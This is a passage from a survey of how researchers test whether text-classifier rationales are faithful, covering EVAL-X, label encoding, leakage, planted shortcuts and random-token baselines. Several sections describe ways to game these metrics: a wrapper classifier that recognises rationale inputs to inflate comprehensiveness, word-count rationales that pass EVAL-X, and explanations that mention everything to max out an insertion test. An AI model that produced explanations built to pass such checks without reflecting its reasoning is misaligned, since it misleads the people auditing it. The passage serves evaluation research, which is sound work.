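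The same explainer did very well with people on film reviews, but it used a narrower vocabulary than attention did. The entropy of its chosen words was 6.05, compared with 9.38 for attention, and it fell to 3.72 in a version that always had access to the classifier's prediction. A few stock words such as "good" and "bad" can indicate the label of almost any review without showing much about why a particular review received it.

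Vo and colleagues also let their students answer "neutral / can't decide" after seeing ten keywords. Students did so for 8.41% of the reviews with AIM, 12.22% with L2X and 19.22% with LIME. If these answers count as failures instead of being left out, students labelled about 83% of the reviews correctly with AIM, 73% with L2X and 68% with LIME. LIME then looks worse than L2X, although its reported accuracy was a percentage point higher.

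Vo and colleagues say that readers may answer "neutral" because the keywords are all neutral or because positive and negative words balance out. They use the share of "neutral" answers as a stand-in for purity, the share of stop words and punctuation, but this fits only the first case. A list of "superb" and "thin" contains no stop words and can still leave a reader undecided.

### Texts whose label people dispute

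Sometimes the full text doesn't settle the label either. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, collected at least ten judgements for each of 122 sentence pairs. Annotators decided whether the first sentence made the second true, false or neither, and could choose several labels. They also highlighted words and explained their choices.

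Annotators chose a single label in 83% of the responses, so most of the variation came from disagreement between people who had each settled on one answer. In one example, one sentence said that most pundits sided with the commentator George Stephanopoulos on air strikes, and the other said that his position had given him a very large following among pundits. The judgements were 40% true, 30% neither and 30% false, an entropy of 1.57 bits out of a possible 1.58. One annotator equated "most pundits" with a very large following, while another objected that "most" could mean two out of three.

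Word meaning alone accounted for the disagreement in 21 pairs, and different assumptions about what was probable accounted for 28. These numbers don't show how common disputes are in general, because the researchers chose 110 of the pairs from an earlier study of disagreement. The other 12 had unanimous labels in the original dataset, but the new annotators disagreed about those too.

In one of these 12 pairs, the first sentence said that wax models were on display in a museum, and the second that thousands of people came to see them. An annotator who judged the second sentence true argued that museums attract crowds, while one who chose "neither" pointed out that the text gave no visitor numbers. Both could reasonably have highlighted "museum" and "thousands of people". They differed in how they connected those words, which a rationale doesn't show. Jiang and colleagues also found that highlights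 alone were not effective explanations.

Disagreement about labels can carry over to rationales. In the revised version of *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024), three people marked evidence for and against climate claims. They agreed on the tokens with an average kappa of only 0.36. One claim was that the polar bear population has been growing, with no place or starting date given. The language models' rationales also agreed poorly with the human ones on this task, with kappas of 0.12 to 0.24, compared with mostly 0.4 to 0.6 on English film reviews.

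Brandl and Eberle checked whether ambiguous words could explain this gap. Lexical ambiguity was 54.07% in the film reviews, 54.03% in the news articles about forced labour and 54.10% in the climate texts. These figures vary too little to explain such a large difference, so they attribute the low agreement to the difficulty of the task. The forced-labour articles support this conclusion, since agreement within them ranged from 0.12 to 0.48 depending on the model and on which sign of forced labour it had to find.

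Ambiguous words could still have an effect within a single text. The percentages describe whole corpora, not the words in the rationales, and the paper doesn't define them. They may be the share of words with more than one dictionary sense, which would probably be similar in most English texts. The climate task also gave annotators and models more ways to disagree, because each token could count as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant.

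### Words that lower a classifier's confidence

A rationale for the predicted label normally leaves out the words that count against that label. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations*, Chen, Du and Ji (2022) argue that users should see these words too. In their example, a classifier labels a review positive with 69% confidence. Removing "dreadful" and "hard" raises its confidence to 93%.

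The researchers find such words with two ordinary attribution methods, occlusion and a sampled version of Shapley values. If leaving out a word raises the probability from 0.69 to 0.80, occlusion gives it a score of −0.11. They call the words with the lowest scores "uncertain words". Before scoring the words, they adjusted the classifiers so that the predicted probabilities would better match how often the classifiers were right.

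Chen, Du and Ji tested BERT and RoBERTa on film reviews, toxic comments and politicians' tweets. Removing the five or ten lowest-scoring words generally raised the classifiers' confidence. This rise is largely expected from the scores, and part of it may come from the unnatural texts that removing words produces. The paper cites earlier work in which confidence increased as researchers shortened the input.

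"Great" supported positive predictions and lowered confidence in negative ones, and "bad" did the reverse. Such words have little label ambiguity, so a classifier can be uncertain even when the individual words are clear, because a text contains clear words for both labels. Negations such as "not" and "no" also appeared among the words associated with uncertainty, but not among the leading words that supported a label.

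In a test with people, using BERT on film reviews with Shapley values, participants guessed the predicted label correctly from ordinary rationales in 67.5% of cases. They judged correctly whether removing the uncertain words would raise confidence in 87.5% of cases. The two scores are hard to compare because the questions differ, and "yes" was probably the right answer to the second one most of the time, since the methods pick words that should have this effect. On the politicians' tweets, people did worse on the second question in three of four comparisons. Still, 71% of the participants wanted to see the uncertain words as well as the ordinary rationales.

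### When should a rationale be ambiguous?

Suppose a classifier gives the invented film review a positive probability of only 0.55, because "thin" lowers it almost as much as "superb" raises it. The rationale "superb, thin" leaves a reader undecided, but it faithfully reflects the classifier's low confidence. "Superb, never, acting" would be clearer but would hide the reason for that low confidence.

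If the classifier predicts a label with probability 0.92 and the rationale is "plot, acting, was", a reader can't tell from those words which label it predicted. The explanation may have missed the important words. Measuring sufficiency can reveal this, because the probability would then be much lower with only those three words as input. But if it is still 0.92, the classifier may have learned a pattern that people don't recognise, as it did with "Posting", and the rationale could be both faithful and puzzling.

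Sufficiency is much less useful when the predicted probability is 0.55, because three stop words might score almost as well as "superb, thin". Removing each word separately is a better check. The probability should rise without "thin" and fall without "superb".

A clear rationale doesn't show that the classifier is confident. Vo and colleagues used AIM to pick ten words for each label from every film review, then gave each set to the classifier on its own. The classifier predicted the intended label 98% of the time for one label and 99% for the other. So nearly every review contained ten words that would make the classifier predict "positive" and ten others that would make it predict "negative".

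This also makes it risky to show evidence for both labels without showing how strong it is. For a review full of praise for a short film, AIM's negative keywords included "stupidity" and "banality", which the reviewer had used to criticise modern culture. Showing the strength may not be enough either, since the people in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's third task saw the probabilities too and still mostly agreed with the classifier.

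When a text is disputed, a classifier's probability of 0.55 could mean either that 55% of people would choose that label or that every reader would hesitate. Treviso and Martins recorded when readers of keywords were unsure, Jiang and colleagues recorded when readers of full texts disagreed, and Chen, Du and Ji recorded how confident the classifiers were. None of them measured all three on the same texts, so it is still an inference that ambiguous rationales tend to come from disputed texts or uncertain classifiers.

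## How can a rationale score well without being faithful?

Researchers mostly score a rationale by keeping or removing its words, by having a second model predict the label from it, or by comparing it with words that people marked. A rationale can do well on any of these tests without showing what the classifier used. Sometimes this happens because the explainer was trained to score well, but ordinary attribution methods can also score well by accident.

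### Label encoding

Explainers such as L2X train jointly with a helper network, so the two can learn a code. For example, the explainer might select a full stop for positive texts and a comma for negative ones, and the helper would learn to predict the label from the punctuation mark. The same thing happens between the selector and predictor in degeneration.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that joint training favours such codes. The best solution under the training objective selects at most one token per text if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many tokens as labels, and training penalises longer selections. In a text of 200 tokens, that token can be in any of 200 positions, far more than the two needed to encode a binary label. Different selections can also signal different degrees of certainty, so the helper doesn't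 have to use the words themselves.

In the clearest demonstration, L2X selected one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and the helper identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy. The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, so the information must have come from the selected pixel's position.

Training a new model on the selected parts, as a variant of ROAR does, doesn't expose the code because the new model can learn it too. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues therefore proposed EVAL-X, which trains a separate evaluator to predict the true label from randomly chosen parts of the input. For each training example, it keeps each feature (a pixel or a token) with a probability of 50%. Whether a full stop stays in a review is random, so its presence doesn't signal a label.

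Researchers then give the evaluator the explainer's selections. If its accuracy is much lower than the helper's, the selections probably encode the label. The results for handwritten digits were as follows:

| Explainer | Accuracy of the helper | Accuracy of the evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

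INVASE is another jointly trained explainer. REAL-X, the paper's own remedy, trains the helper only on random selections, so the helper can't learn a code from the explainer. BASE-X is a control that optimises its selections as REAL-X does but trains the two networks jointly. L2X's 11.4% is close to chance for ten digits. On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, accuracy with L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0%.

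These experiments show that encoding can greatly inflate accuracy, but not how often it happens with text. For each method, the researchers used the fewest features that kept accuracy within 5% of a full-input model's. For L2X this was a single pixel, which favours encoding. On film reviews, L2X's ten words usually led the original classifier to the same prediction as the full review. That classifier had not been trained with L2X, so an arbitrary code of full stops and commas would probably have failed.

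A short rationale can also get a low EVAL-X score because the evaluator was not trained on inputs that short. In a 231-word review, the random selection used in training keeps about 115 words and almost never fewer than 90, while a rationale may have only ten. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues compared the evaluator with separate models trained for each subset of features and found similar results, but that check is practical only for inputs with few features.

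REAL-X may also be hard to use with text. It resembles the random-selection training that failed completely when Liu, Deng and colleagues tried it on reviews. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) could not get REAL-X to train on hospital notes with any of five settings.

### Passing EVAL-X with word counts

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, tested whether a rationale could pass EVAL-X without any information about the classifier except its predicted label. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.) Their method counts words in the training data. For the predicted label ŷ, it gives each word w in the text the likelihood ratio

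ratio(w) = frequency of w in texts labelled ŷ / frequency of w in texts with other labels

and selects the k words with the highest ratios. Suppose "superb" appears in 90 of 1,000 positive reviews and 10 of 1,000 negative ones. If the classifier predicts "positive", the ratio is 0.09 / 0.01 = 9. "Bored", with 20 positive and 80 negative reviews, has a ratio of 0.25. If the classifier predicted "negative" for the same text, the ratios would be 1/9 and 4, and "bored" would rank far above "superb". The method can thus produce a convincing list for either label, even if the classifier relied entirely on "acting".

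Hsia and colleagues applied this to film reviews, with a BERT classifier that was 92.5% accurate. They counted a method as caught if the evaluator's accuracy was more than 10% below the classifier's. They chose this threshold themselves, since the original proposal describes only a sharp decline.

| Words selected | Evaluator's accuracy | Caught? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 61.5% | Yes |
| 5 | 77.6% | Yes |
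| 10 | 83.7% | No |
| 20 | 89.4% | No |
| 50 | 91.7% | No |
| 100 | 92.4% | No |

The pass at ten words is narrow. Results across five versions of the evaluator had a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so some versions may well have caught it. The result is much clearer with 20 words or more.

In a second method, someone with access to the evaluator looks for any one word that makes it output the predicted label. That word alone then earns an excellent score. To do without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of the evaluator and combined their outputs by voting. The resulting rationales met the researchers' threshold for accuracy at 50 words or more.

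EVAL-X tests whether the selected words support the label. "Superb" is real evidence of a positive review, unlike a full stop, so EVAL-X is a reasonable test for meaningless codes. But a good EVAL-X score is not evidence of faithfulness, because the word counts would be the same for any classifier trained on those reviews.

### When does a selection encode the label?

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, offer a definition that covers both meaningless codes and informative words. A selection encodes the label if knowing that the explainer chose certain words adds information about the label beyond what those words provide. In symbols, encoding occurs when

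P(y | the text contains these words, and the explainer selected them) ≠ P(y | the text contains these words)

for selections that occur with more than zero probability. The definition also takes the words' positions into account.

If an explainer selects full stops mainly from positive reviews, the selection might raise the probability of a positive label from 50% to 90%. In the invented counts, 90% of reviews containing "superb" are already positive. If a likelihood-ratio explainer selects that word only when the classifier correctly predicts "positive", the selection raises the probability to 100%. Both cases count as encoding, but the selection adds 40 percentage points in the first case and only 10 in the second.

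Real words can also mislead a reader about what they describe. One of the paper's example reviews has the form "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." An explainer could predict a negative label from "not great" but select "terrible", which occurs more often in bad reviews. A reader would assume the reviewer called the film terrible.

Puli and colleagues also respond to the attack on EVAL-X. They prove that a selection with the best possible EVAL-X score, measured by the log-probability of the true label, can't encode. But a short rationale usually can't reach that score, so the guarantee usually doesn't apply to it.

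One counterexample uses three coin flips, a, b and c, each recorded as 0 or 1. The label matches a 90% of the time when c is 1, and matches b 90% of the time when c is 0. An explainer that may show only one value shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. Someone who knows only the value of a can guess the label correctly 70% of the time. Someone who also knows that the explainer chose a because c is 1 can guess correctly 90% of the time. The rationale never shows c, although c determines which value matters. Yet no other one-value explainer scores higher on EVAL-X, and always showing c would do no better than guessing.

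This rationale is incomplete but still useful, because the value it shows did influence the label. The definition therefore covers everything from an arbitrary code to a useful rationale that leaves out one condition.

The paper's own score, STRIPE-X, uses a measure of how much information the act of selection adds. Puli and colleagues prove that STRIPE-X ranks every selection method that doesn't encode above every one that does, and they used it to find encoding in film-review rationales written by language models. But an explainer that always selects the first word of a text doesn't encode, because its choice never varies, so it must score above an explainer that selects "superb" but encodes even slightly. STRIPE-X may therefore be more useful for detecting encoding than for measuring overall quality.

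### Label leakage in attributions

An attribution method can exaggerate the evidence for a label even when no explainer is trained. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients score words for one class at a time and give low or negative scores to words that count against it, so keeping only the top k words leaves those out. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath call these methods class-dependent and show that the resulting rationales can make the chosen class look more likely than it is.

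In one of their examples, a discharge note containing the words "denies chest pain" suggests a 55% chance that the patient will return to hospital. Without "denies", the chance might appear to be 80%. A rationale for "readmission" would tend to leave out "denies" because it counts against readmission.

When researchers explain the true label instead of the predicted one, a rationale can predict the label better than the full input does. The proof uses an event with probability (x₁ + x₂)/2, where x₂ is always 0.5 and x₁ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. When x₁ is 0.1, the probability is 0.3. If the event happens, the explanation shows only x₂, which suggests a probability of 0.5. If it doesn't, the explanation shows only x₁, which suggests the correct 0.7 probability of no event. The explanation makes the actual outcome look at least as likely as the full input does, but only because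 the outcome determined which variable to show.

A rationale for the predicted label can't have this advantage on average, because the classifier computes its prediction from the text, and the selected words can't contain more information about the true label than the whole text does. The rationale can still make the predicted label look too likely in individual cases, as in the hospital note.

A rationale scores better on ERASER's sufficiency when it raises the predicted probability above that for the full text. For the note, the score would be 0.55 − 0.80 = −0.25, which counts as better than zero because lower is better. Carton and colleagues' version sets negative differences to zero, so the rationale gets a perfect score. Using the absolute difference would instead count the increase as an error of 0.25.

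Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath tested explanation methods for leakage on heart recordings, retinal images and hospital notes. When many class-dependent methods were given the true label, the evaluator predicted that label better from the features they selected than from the full input. An imperfect evaluator could cause the same pattern. But with two new methods that can't leak on average, the evaluator did only slightly better than with the full input, which suggests that leakage caused most of the larger gains.

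These new methods, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, are the paper's proposed remedy. They calculate Shapley values but change what a set of tokens S is worth:

v(S) = −D( P(Y | full text) ‖ P(Y | S) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label probabilities for the full text and those for a set of tokens. An evaluator trained on random subsets estimates both. A set of tokens scores well if it keeps the probabilities of all labels close to those for the full text. In the example note, a rationale that raises the probability of readmission from 55% to 80% has a divergence of 0.55 ln(0.55/0.80) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.20), or about 0.16. One that includes "denies" and stays at 55% has a divergence of zero, so it scores better even though it supports readmission less strongly.

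The remedy worked less well for text than for the other data. For the hospital notes, the researchers averaged the log-probability of the true label over rationales of different lengths. Class-dependent methods were applied to the predicted label. LIME and a version of SHAP tied for the best score, −0.614, while SHAP-KL scored −0.618 and FastSHAP-KL −0.634. The differences are small, since these scores correspond to probabilities of roughly 53% to 54%. On the heart recordings and retinal images, a method of the proposed type did best.

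Leaving out evidence against a class isn't always a mistake. A chemist may want to find which parts of a molecule make it more likely to stop bacteria from growing, and Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath consider class-dependent methods useful for questions like this. The rationale misleads only if the reader takes it as a summary of all the evidence.

### Inflating comprehensiveness

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on the classifier's default answer to an empty text and on how it handles texts with missing words. Hsia and colleagues showed how far someone can exploit the second dependence. They built a wrapper around an existing classifier, with a detector that distinguishes complete texts, rationales on their own and texts without their rationales. For the last two, the detector also learns to identify which label the rationale is for, so with two labels it distinguishes five cases.

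If the input looks like a complete text, the wrapper passes it to the original classifier. It outputs a probability of 1 for the label if the input is a rationale on its own, and 0 if the input is a text without its rationale. For the invented film review, the wrapper would keep the full text's 0.92 but replace the rationale's 0.88 with 1 and the remaining text's 0.40 with 0. Comprehensiveness would rise from 0.52 to 0.92, and sufficiency would improve from 0.04 to −0.08.

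The table shows results for film reviews, using the highest-scoring 10% of tokens as the rationale. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so their values are converted back to ERASER's scale here.

| Rationale from | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after | Sufficiency before | Sufficiency after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
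| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random selection | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

The classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4, and Hsia and colleagues kept the same rationales for the original texts. On BoolQ, comprehensiveness rose from 0.05 to 0.59 for attention weights and from 0.09 to 0.73 for LIME. On film reviews, sufficiency had less room to improve than comprehensiveness, because the original classifier already gave rationales alone an average probability of 85.8%. It gave texts without their rationales 77.7%, so the wrapper could lower that probability a great deal.

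The paper gives identical figures for random rationales on film reviews and BoolQ, which may be a copying error. These figures account for most of the average improvement of 0.05 in sufficiency on film reviews, but the large rise in comprehensiveness doesn't depend on them.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses versions of both metrics that count changed labels instead of measuring probabilities. The wrapper would do well on these too, because it assigns a different label to any text it identifies as lacking its rationale.

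The wrapped classifier is a different classifier from the original, and the metric correctly measures how strongly it reacts to missing words. But both classifiers give the same predictions and rationales for complete reviews, so the difference between 0.18 and 0.89 has nothing to do with how either one handles those reviews.

A better defence is for benchmark organisers to supply the classifier. The wrapper needs a new detector for each combination of classifier and explanation method, so someone who submits only token scores can't use it. This protects comparisons of attribution methods, but not of selector-predictor models, which include their own classifier. The experiment doesn't show that any published method inflated its scores this way, whether on purpose or by accident.

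### Agreement with human highlights

Scores for agreement with people don't depend on how a classifier reacts to altered texts, but they can favour function words. DeYoung and colleagues compare a rationale with the marked words by token-level F1, which combines precision (the share of selected tokens that people marked) and recall (the share of marked tokens that the rationale contains):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

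Suppose people marked the phrase "a truly great film":

| Rationale | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| great | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| a, film | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| a, great, film | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

"Great" is the only word in these rationales that conveys the opinion, but the rationale "a, film", which omits it, scores higher. Function words raise the score here because people usually mark whole phrases. If a method selected "a" from an unmarked part of the review, precision would fall.

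Adding a token to a rationale generally raises its expected F1 if the chance that people marked the token is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.40, for example, any token with more than a 20% chance of having been marked raises the expected score. In the SST rationales of Carton and colleagues, the marked words cover about 35% of the text, so even tokens added at random should raise F1 on average until it reaches about 0.70. In full film reviews, where people marked about 11% of the text, random additions stop raising it at roughly 0.23.

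DeYoung and colleagues also count how many selected spans match a marked one. Two spans match when more than half of the tokens they cover together appear in both. "Great film" fails because it has exactly half, while "truly great film" passes.

Other versions of this score can be mistaken for independent evidence. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, defines both token F1 and a score based on intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of tokens in at least one of the two rationales. The score is 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), which always equals F1 for a single text, so a method that does well on one does well on the other. For "great", IoU is 0.25 and both scores are 0.40.

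The gain from function words follows from the formula, but the size of its effect on published rankings is inferred. Comparing rationales of equal length removes the reward for extra words, though "a, great, film" and "truly, great, film" would still score the same. Ignoring stop words would separate them, but it would also hide negation if the stop-word list includes "not". *Disagreeing Rationales* includes a softer measure that accounts for how many annotators marked each token, which would help if most people marked "great" and only a few marked "a".

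No version of these scores can establish faithfulness, because none uses the classifier. Schuff, Adel and colleagues point out in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) that an explanation stays just as plausible if someone replaces the system behind it.

Schuff, Adel and colleagues also found that agreement scores may be a poor guide to what people find useful. HotpotQA is a public benchmark in which systems answer questions and select the sentences that support their answers. It ranks systems by a score that combines F1 for the answer with F1 for the selected sentences. The researchers had 75 people rate the output of ten submitted systems and five artificial ones. Most correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were below 0.5. The correlation between the ranking score and the ratings also weakened over time, from moderately positive to sometimes negative, as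 Goodhart's law predicts. But the study included only ten real systems spread over several years, so the trend could easily depend on a few of them.

### Explanations that mention everything

Researchers can test a language model's explanations of its own predictions by inserting words into a text. When an insertion changes the prediction, they check whether the explanation mentions the inserted words, and the score is the share of these explanations that do. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proves that a model can get a perfect score on any dataset even if its explanations have no connection with which insertions changed its predictions. For example, a model that repeats the whole text as its explanation always mentions the inserted words.

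The proof shows that a model could score well this way, but not that current models do. To guard against this, researchers can also check how often explanations mention insertions that didn't affect the prediction, since a model that repeats the whole text would mention those every time too.

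## Which tests separate faithful rationales from misleading ones?

When researchers insert a word into a text and the prediction changes, they can check an explanation against one known fact. Planting words in the training data tells them much more, because they can make those words decide the label. Most other tests lack a known answer. EVAL-X mainly detects rationales that convey the label through a meaningless code. Random-label datasets show which token types a method prefers when there is nothing to learn. If people can guess the label from keywords, that shows only that the keywords convey the label.

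### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added nonsense words to classifiers' vocabularies and planted three types of shortcut:

- **Single token.** One nonsense word means "negative" and another means "positive".
- **Token in context.** The same two words indicate the label only if a third nonsense word is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair.** Two words indicate the label by their order, and either word alone means nothing.

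A blog post by Filippova and Ebert (2022), also called *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, gives an example of the third type. The text "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" counts as negative because "zeroa" comes first. Without "onea", it keeps its original positive label.

The researchers created such examples by copying real texts, inserting the words at random positions and setting the label to match the shortcut. The copies made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-word shortcuts, they also put one of the words into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that one word alone would not be a clue.

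They then checked that the classifiers used the shortcuts. They trained BERT and an LSTM, a smaller recurrent network, on short film-review sentences (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments that may be toxic. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, these classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate. Classifiers trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so the other words did not help predict the labels, and the shortcut must have determined the predictions of the classifiers trained with it. On ordinary texts, accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points.

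Precision is the share of the planted words that a method ranks first for a single token, or in the first two places for a pair. The table gives results for SST-2, with BERT first and the LSTM second.

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, size | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 0.51 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 / 0.28 | 0.44 / 0.23 | 0.42 / 0.28 |
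| Gradient × input | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.76 | 0.31 / 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.72 | 0.31 / 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.77 / 0.85 |

Gradient size, the simplest score, worked best for BERT. Its precision was at least 0.96 in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, and 0.87 in the ninth.

Small choices within a method mattered a great deal. A gradient has one component for each number in a token's embedding, and researchers must reduce these to a single score. If the components are 0.9, −0.8 and −0.1, their average is zero, but the gradient's size (the square root of the summed squares) is about 1.2. Averaging can therefore hide a decisive word. For integrated gradients with BERT, starting from the mask token's embedding instead of zeros raised precision for single tokens from 0.29 to 0.71 on SST-2 and from 0.59 to 0.99 on full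 reviews. LIME's precision for ordered pairs in full reviews was 0.44 with 100 altered copies and 0.70 with 1,000. A claim such as "integrated gradients is unfaithful" is therefore too general unless it specifies the settings.

### Why a method can find one shortcut and miss another

With the LSTM, gradient size found single tokens in film reviews almost every time, but its precision in the Wikipedia comments was only 0.37. For pairs, its precision was about 0.5 on all three datasets, and it typically ranked one word at the top and the other much lower. Full film reviews average roughly 200 tokens, and a reader would have to go through the top 50 on average to find both words of an ordered pair.

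Shortcuts made of two tokens are harder to identify because each token's effect depends on the other. Suppose LIME deletes each word from half of its altered copies of the text. Deleting a single-token shortcut always disables it, but deleting "zeroa" matters only in copies that still contain "onea". That is about half of them, so the average effect of "zeroa" is about half as large. Whenever the shortcut is disabled, ordinary words such as "superb" determine the prediction. LIME may then rank "superb" above "zeroa", even though "superb" did not affect the prediction for the full text.

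This doesn't explain why the gradient worked so much better for BERT than for the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that BERT's residual connections, which let signals bypass layers, make its gradients less noisy.

Another possible explanation is that the LSTM learned to follow only one word of a pair. It could still have passed the accuracy checks, because the texts used in them contained the complete shortcut. A method that ranked only that word at the top would then be faithful. However, gradient × input had a precision of 0.92 for ordered pairs with the same type of LSTM, so the classifier probably did use both words.

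### What planted shortcuts leave untested

The planted words were new to the classifier, so the results give little evidence about whether a method favours generic tokens such as full stops or "the". A method that favours rare, odd words could pass. A better test for lexical bias would use a generic token as the shortcut. Researchers could train one classifier that uses exclamation marks to decide the label and another that ignores them. A faithful method should rank the exclamation mark highly only for the first. Bastings and colleagues point out that existing words can serve as shortcuts, as long as no training text contradicts the shortcut.

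Planted words also only test whether a method detects something that is present. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared pairs of texts that differed by an inserted or deleted sentiment signal, and scored internal features of GPT-2 rather than words. The attribution scores identified the features affected by insertions fairly well, with an AUROC (the chance of ranking an affected feature above an unaffected one) of 0.79. For deletions, the AUROC was 0.52, hardly better than guessing. If the same is true of words, a method could pass every shortcut test and still miss that the absence of "not" had affected a classifier's prediction.

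Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, also modified datasets so that the correct attributions were known. They found several faults in the gradient-based scores, attention weights and selector-predictor models they tested, and recommended that developers test new attribution methods this way before using them.

High precision shows that a method, with particular settings, finds one type of shortcut in one type of classifier, but not that its rationale for an ordinary review is faithful, because nobody knows which words the classifier relied on there. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of these methods, points out that human rationales can't provide this ground truth. Failure is easier to interpret, since a method that misses a decisive nonsense word may well miss a decisive real word.

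The test takes a moderate amount of computing. Bastings and colleagues ran all their experiments in 35 hours on Google's specialised chips, though each result comes from a single training run. The bigger obstacle for an auditor is that the test requires the training data and a newly trained copy of the classifier, rather than the one in use.

### Random rationales of equal length

An auditor who can't retrain the classifier can still compare a rationale with the same number of random tokens from the same text. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, show why this comparison is necessary. They trained BERT on one set of reviews, such as Yelp reviews, and calculated rationales for that set and for two others, such as film reviews. Faithfulness scores often rose on the unfamiliar texts, although they had expected them to fall.

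The table shows some of their results for normalised sufficiency, averaged over four rationale lengths. They use the reversed scale of Carton and colleagues, so higher is better. Scaled attention multiplies attention weights by their gradients.

| Trained on → tested on | Random tokens | Integrated gradients | Scaled attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp → Yelp | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Yelp → SST | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
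| SST → SST | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| SST → IMDB | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

For the classifier trained on Yelp, the sufficiency of integrated gradients rose from 0.25 on Yelp to 0.41 on SST. The sufficiency of random tokens also rose to 0.41, so integrated gradients lost its small advantage over them despite its higher score. Both scores may have risen because the classifier was less confident on unfamiliar texts, which can inflate normalised scores.

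Comprehensiveness had the same problem. For a classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of groceries, random tokens scored 0.27, plain attention scored 0.22, and DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation for an all-zero input, scored 0.25. DeepLift also scored below random tokens on two of the datasets when the classifier was tested in the domain it was trained on, so the problem isn't limited to unfamiliar texts. Scaled attention beat random tokens in every comparison.

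Chrysostomou and Aletras sensibly recommend considering an explanation method only if it scores above random tokens. They also suggest that a larger margin means a more faithful explanation, but this is less certain because the margin still depends on how the classifier handles texts with missing words.

Basu and Chakraborty, who base their win rate on the same comparison, found that results also don't carry over from one language to another. A win rate of 50% is no better than random, and theirs ranged from 12.0% to 82.7% across several languages, models and ways of removing words. In French, the win rate was 15.8% for GPT-2 and 80.8% for Llama 3.1. They do not rank the languages, because the datasets also differed in content.

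### When sufficiency and a second classifier disagree

Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, tested classifiers on texts written after their training data. They split six datasets by date. For news articles, the training texts came from 2004 to 2006, and the later test texts from 2007 and early 2008. They divided each method's sufficiency and comprehensiveness by the score for random tokens, so a ratio below 1 means random tokens did better.

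Scaled attention again did best. On Yelp reviews, its ratio was above 2.16 on both metrics in every period. LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP generally failed to beat random tokens. LIME's poor result is surprising because it found most planted shortcuts in another study. The studies used different data and metrics, so it is unclear whether LIME was less faithful here or the metrics understated its faithfulness. The ratios didn't consistently fall as the classifiers became less accurate on later texts.

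Zhao and colleagues suspected that sufficiency was part of the problem, so they added a second test. They trained a new classifier on only the tokens that a method had selected, as in FRESH, and measured how well it reproduced the original classifier's predictions. Gradient × input had higher sufficiency than DeepLift, so its tokens should have worked better if sufficiency were reliable. But DeepLift's tokens worked better. For later Yelp reviews, the new classifier reproduced about 80% of the original predictions when trained on DeepLift's tokens, but only 55% when trained on tokens from gradient × input.

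Zhao and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot trust sufficiency on later texts, and that it is also doubtful on texts from the training period. The disagreement between the sufficiency scores and the new classifier's results is good evidence that sufficiency isn't enough on its own, but it doesn't establish that DeepLift was more faithful. DeepLift's sufficiency may have been lower because the original classifier had never trained on fragments. Training on fragments also meant that the new classifier could learn from words the original had ignored, or from a pattern in the selection that signaled the label.

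Both tests are useful. If a method can't beat random tokens, there is no reason to believe its rationales. Beating them is easy, though, since Hsia and colleagues' word counts would probably do so without any access to the classifier's reasoning. The random-token test only requires running the existing classifier more times, while the second test requires training a new classifier for every attribution method. The second test also shows only that the selected tokens carry information about the predictions.

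### A baseline matched for frequency and word class

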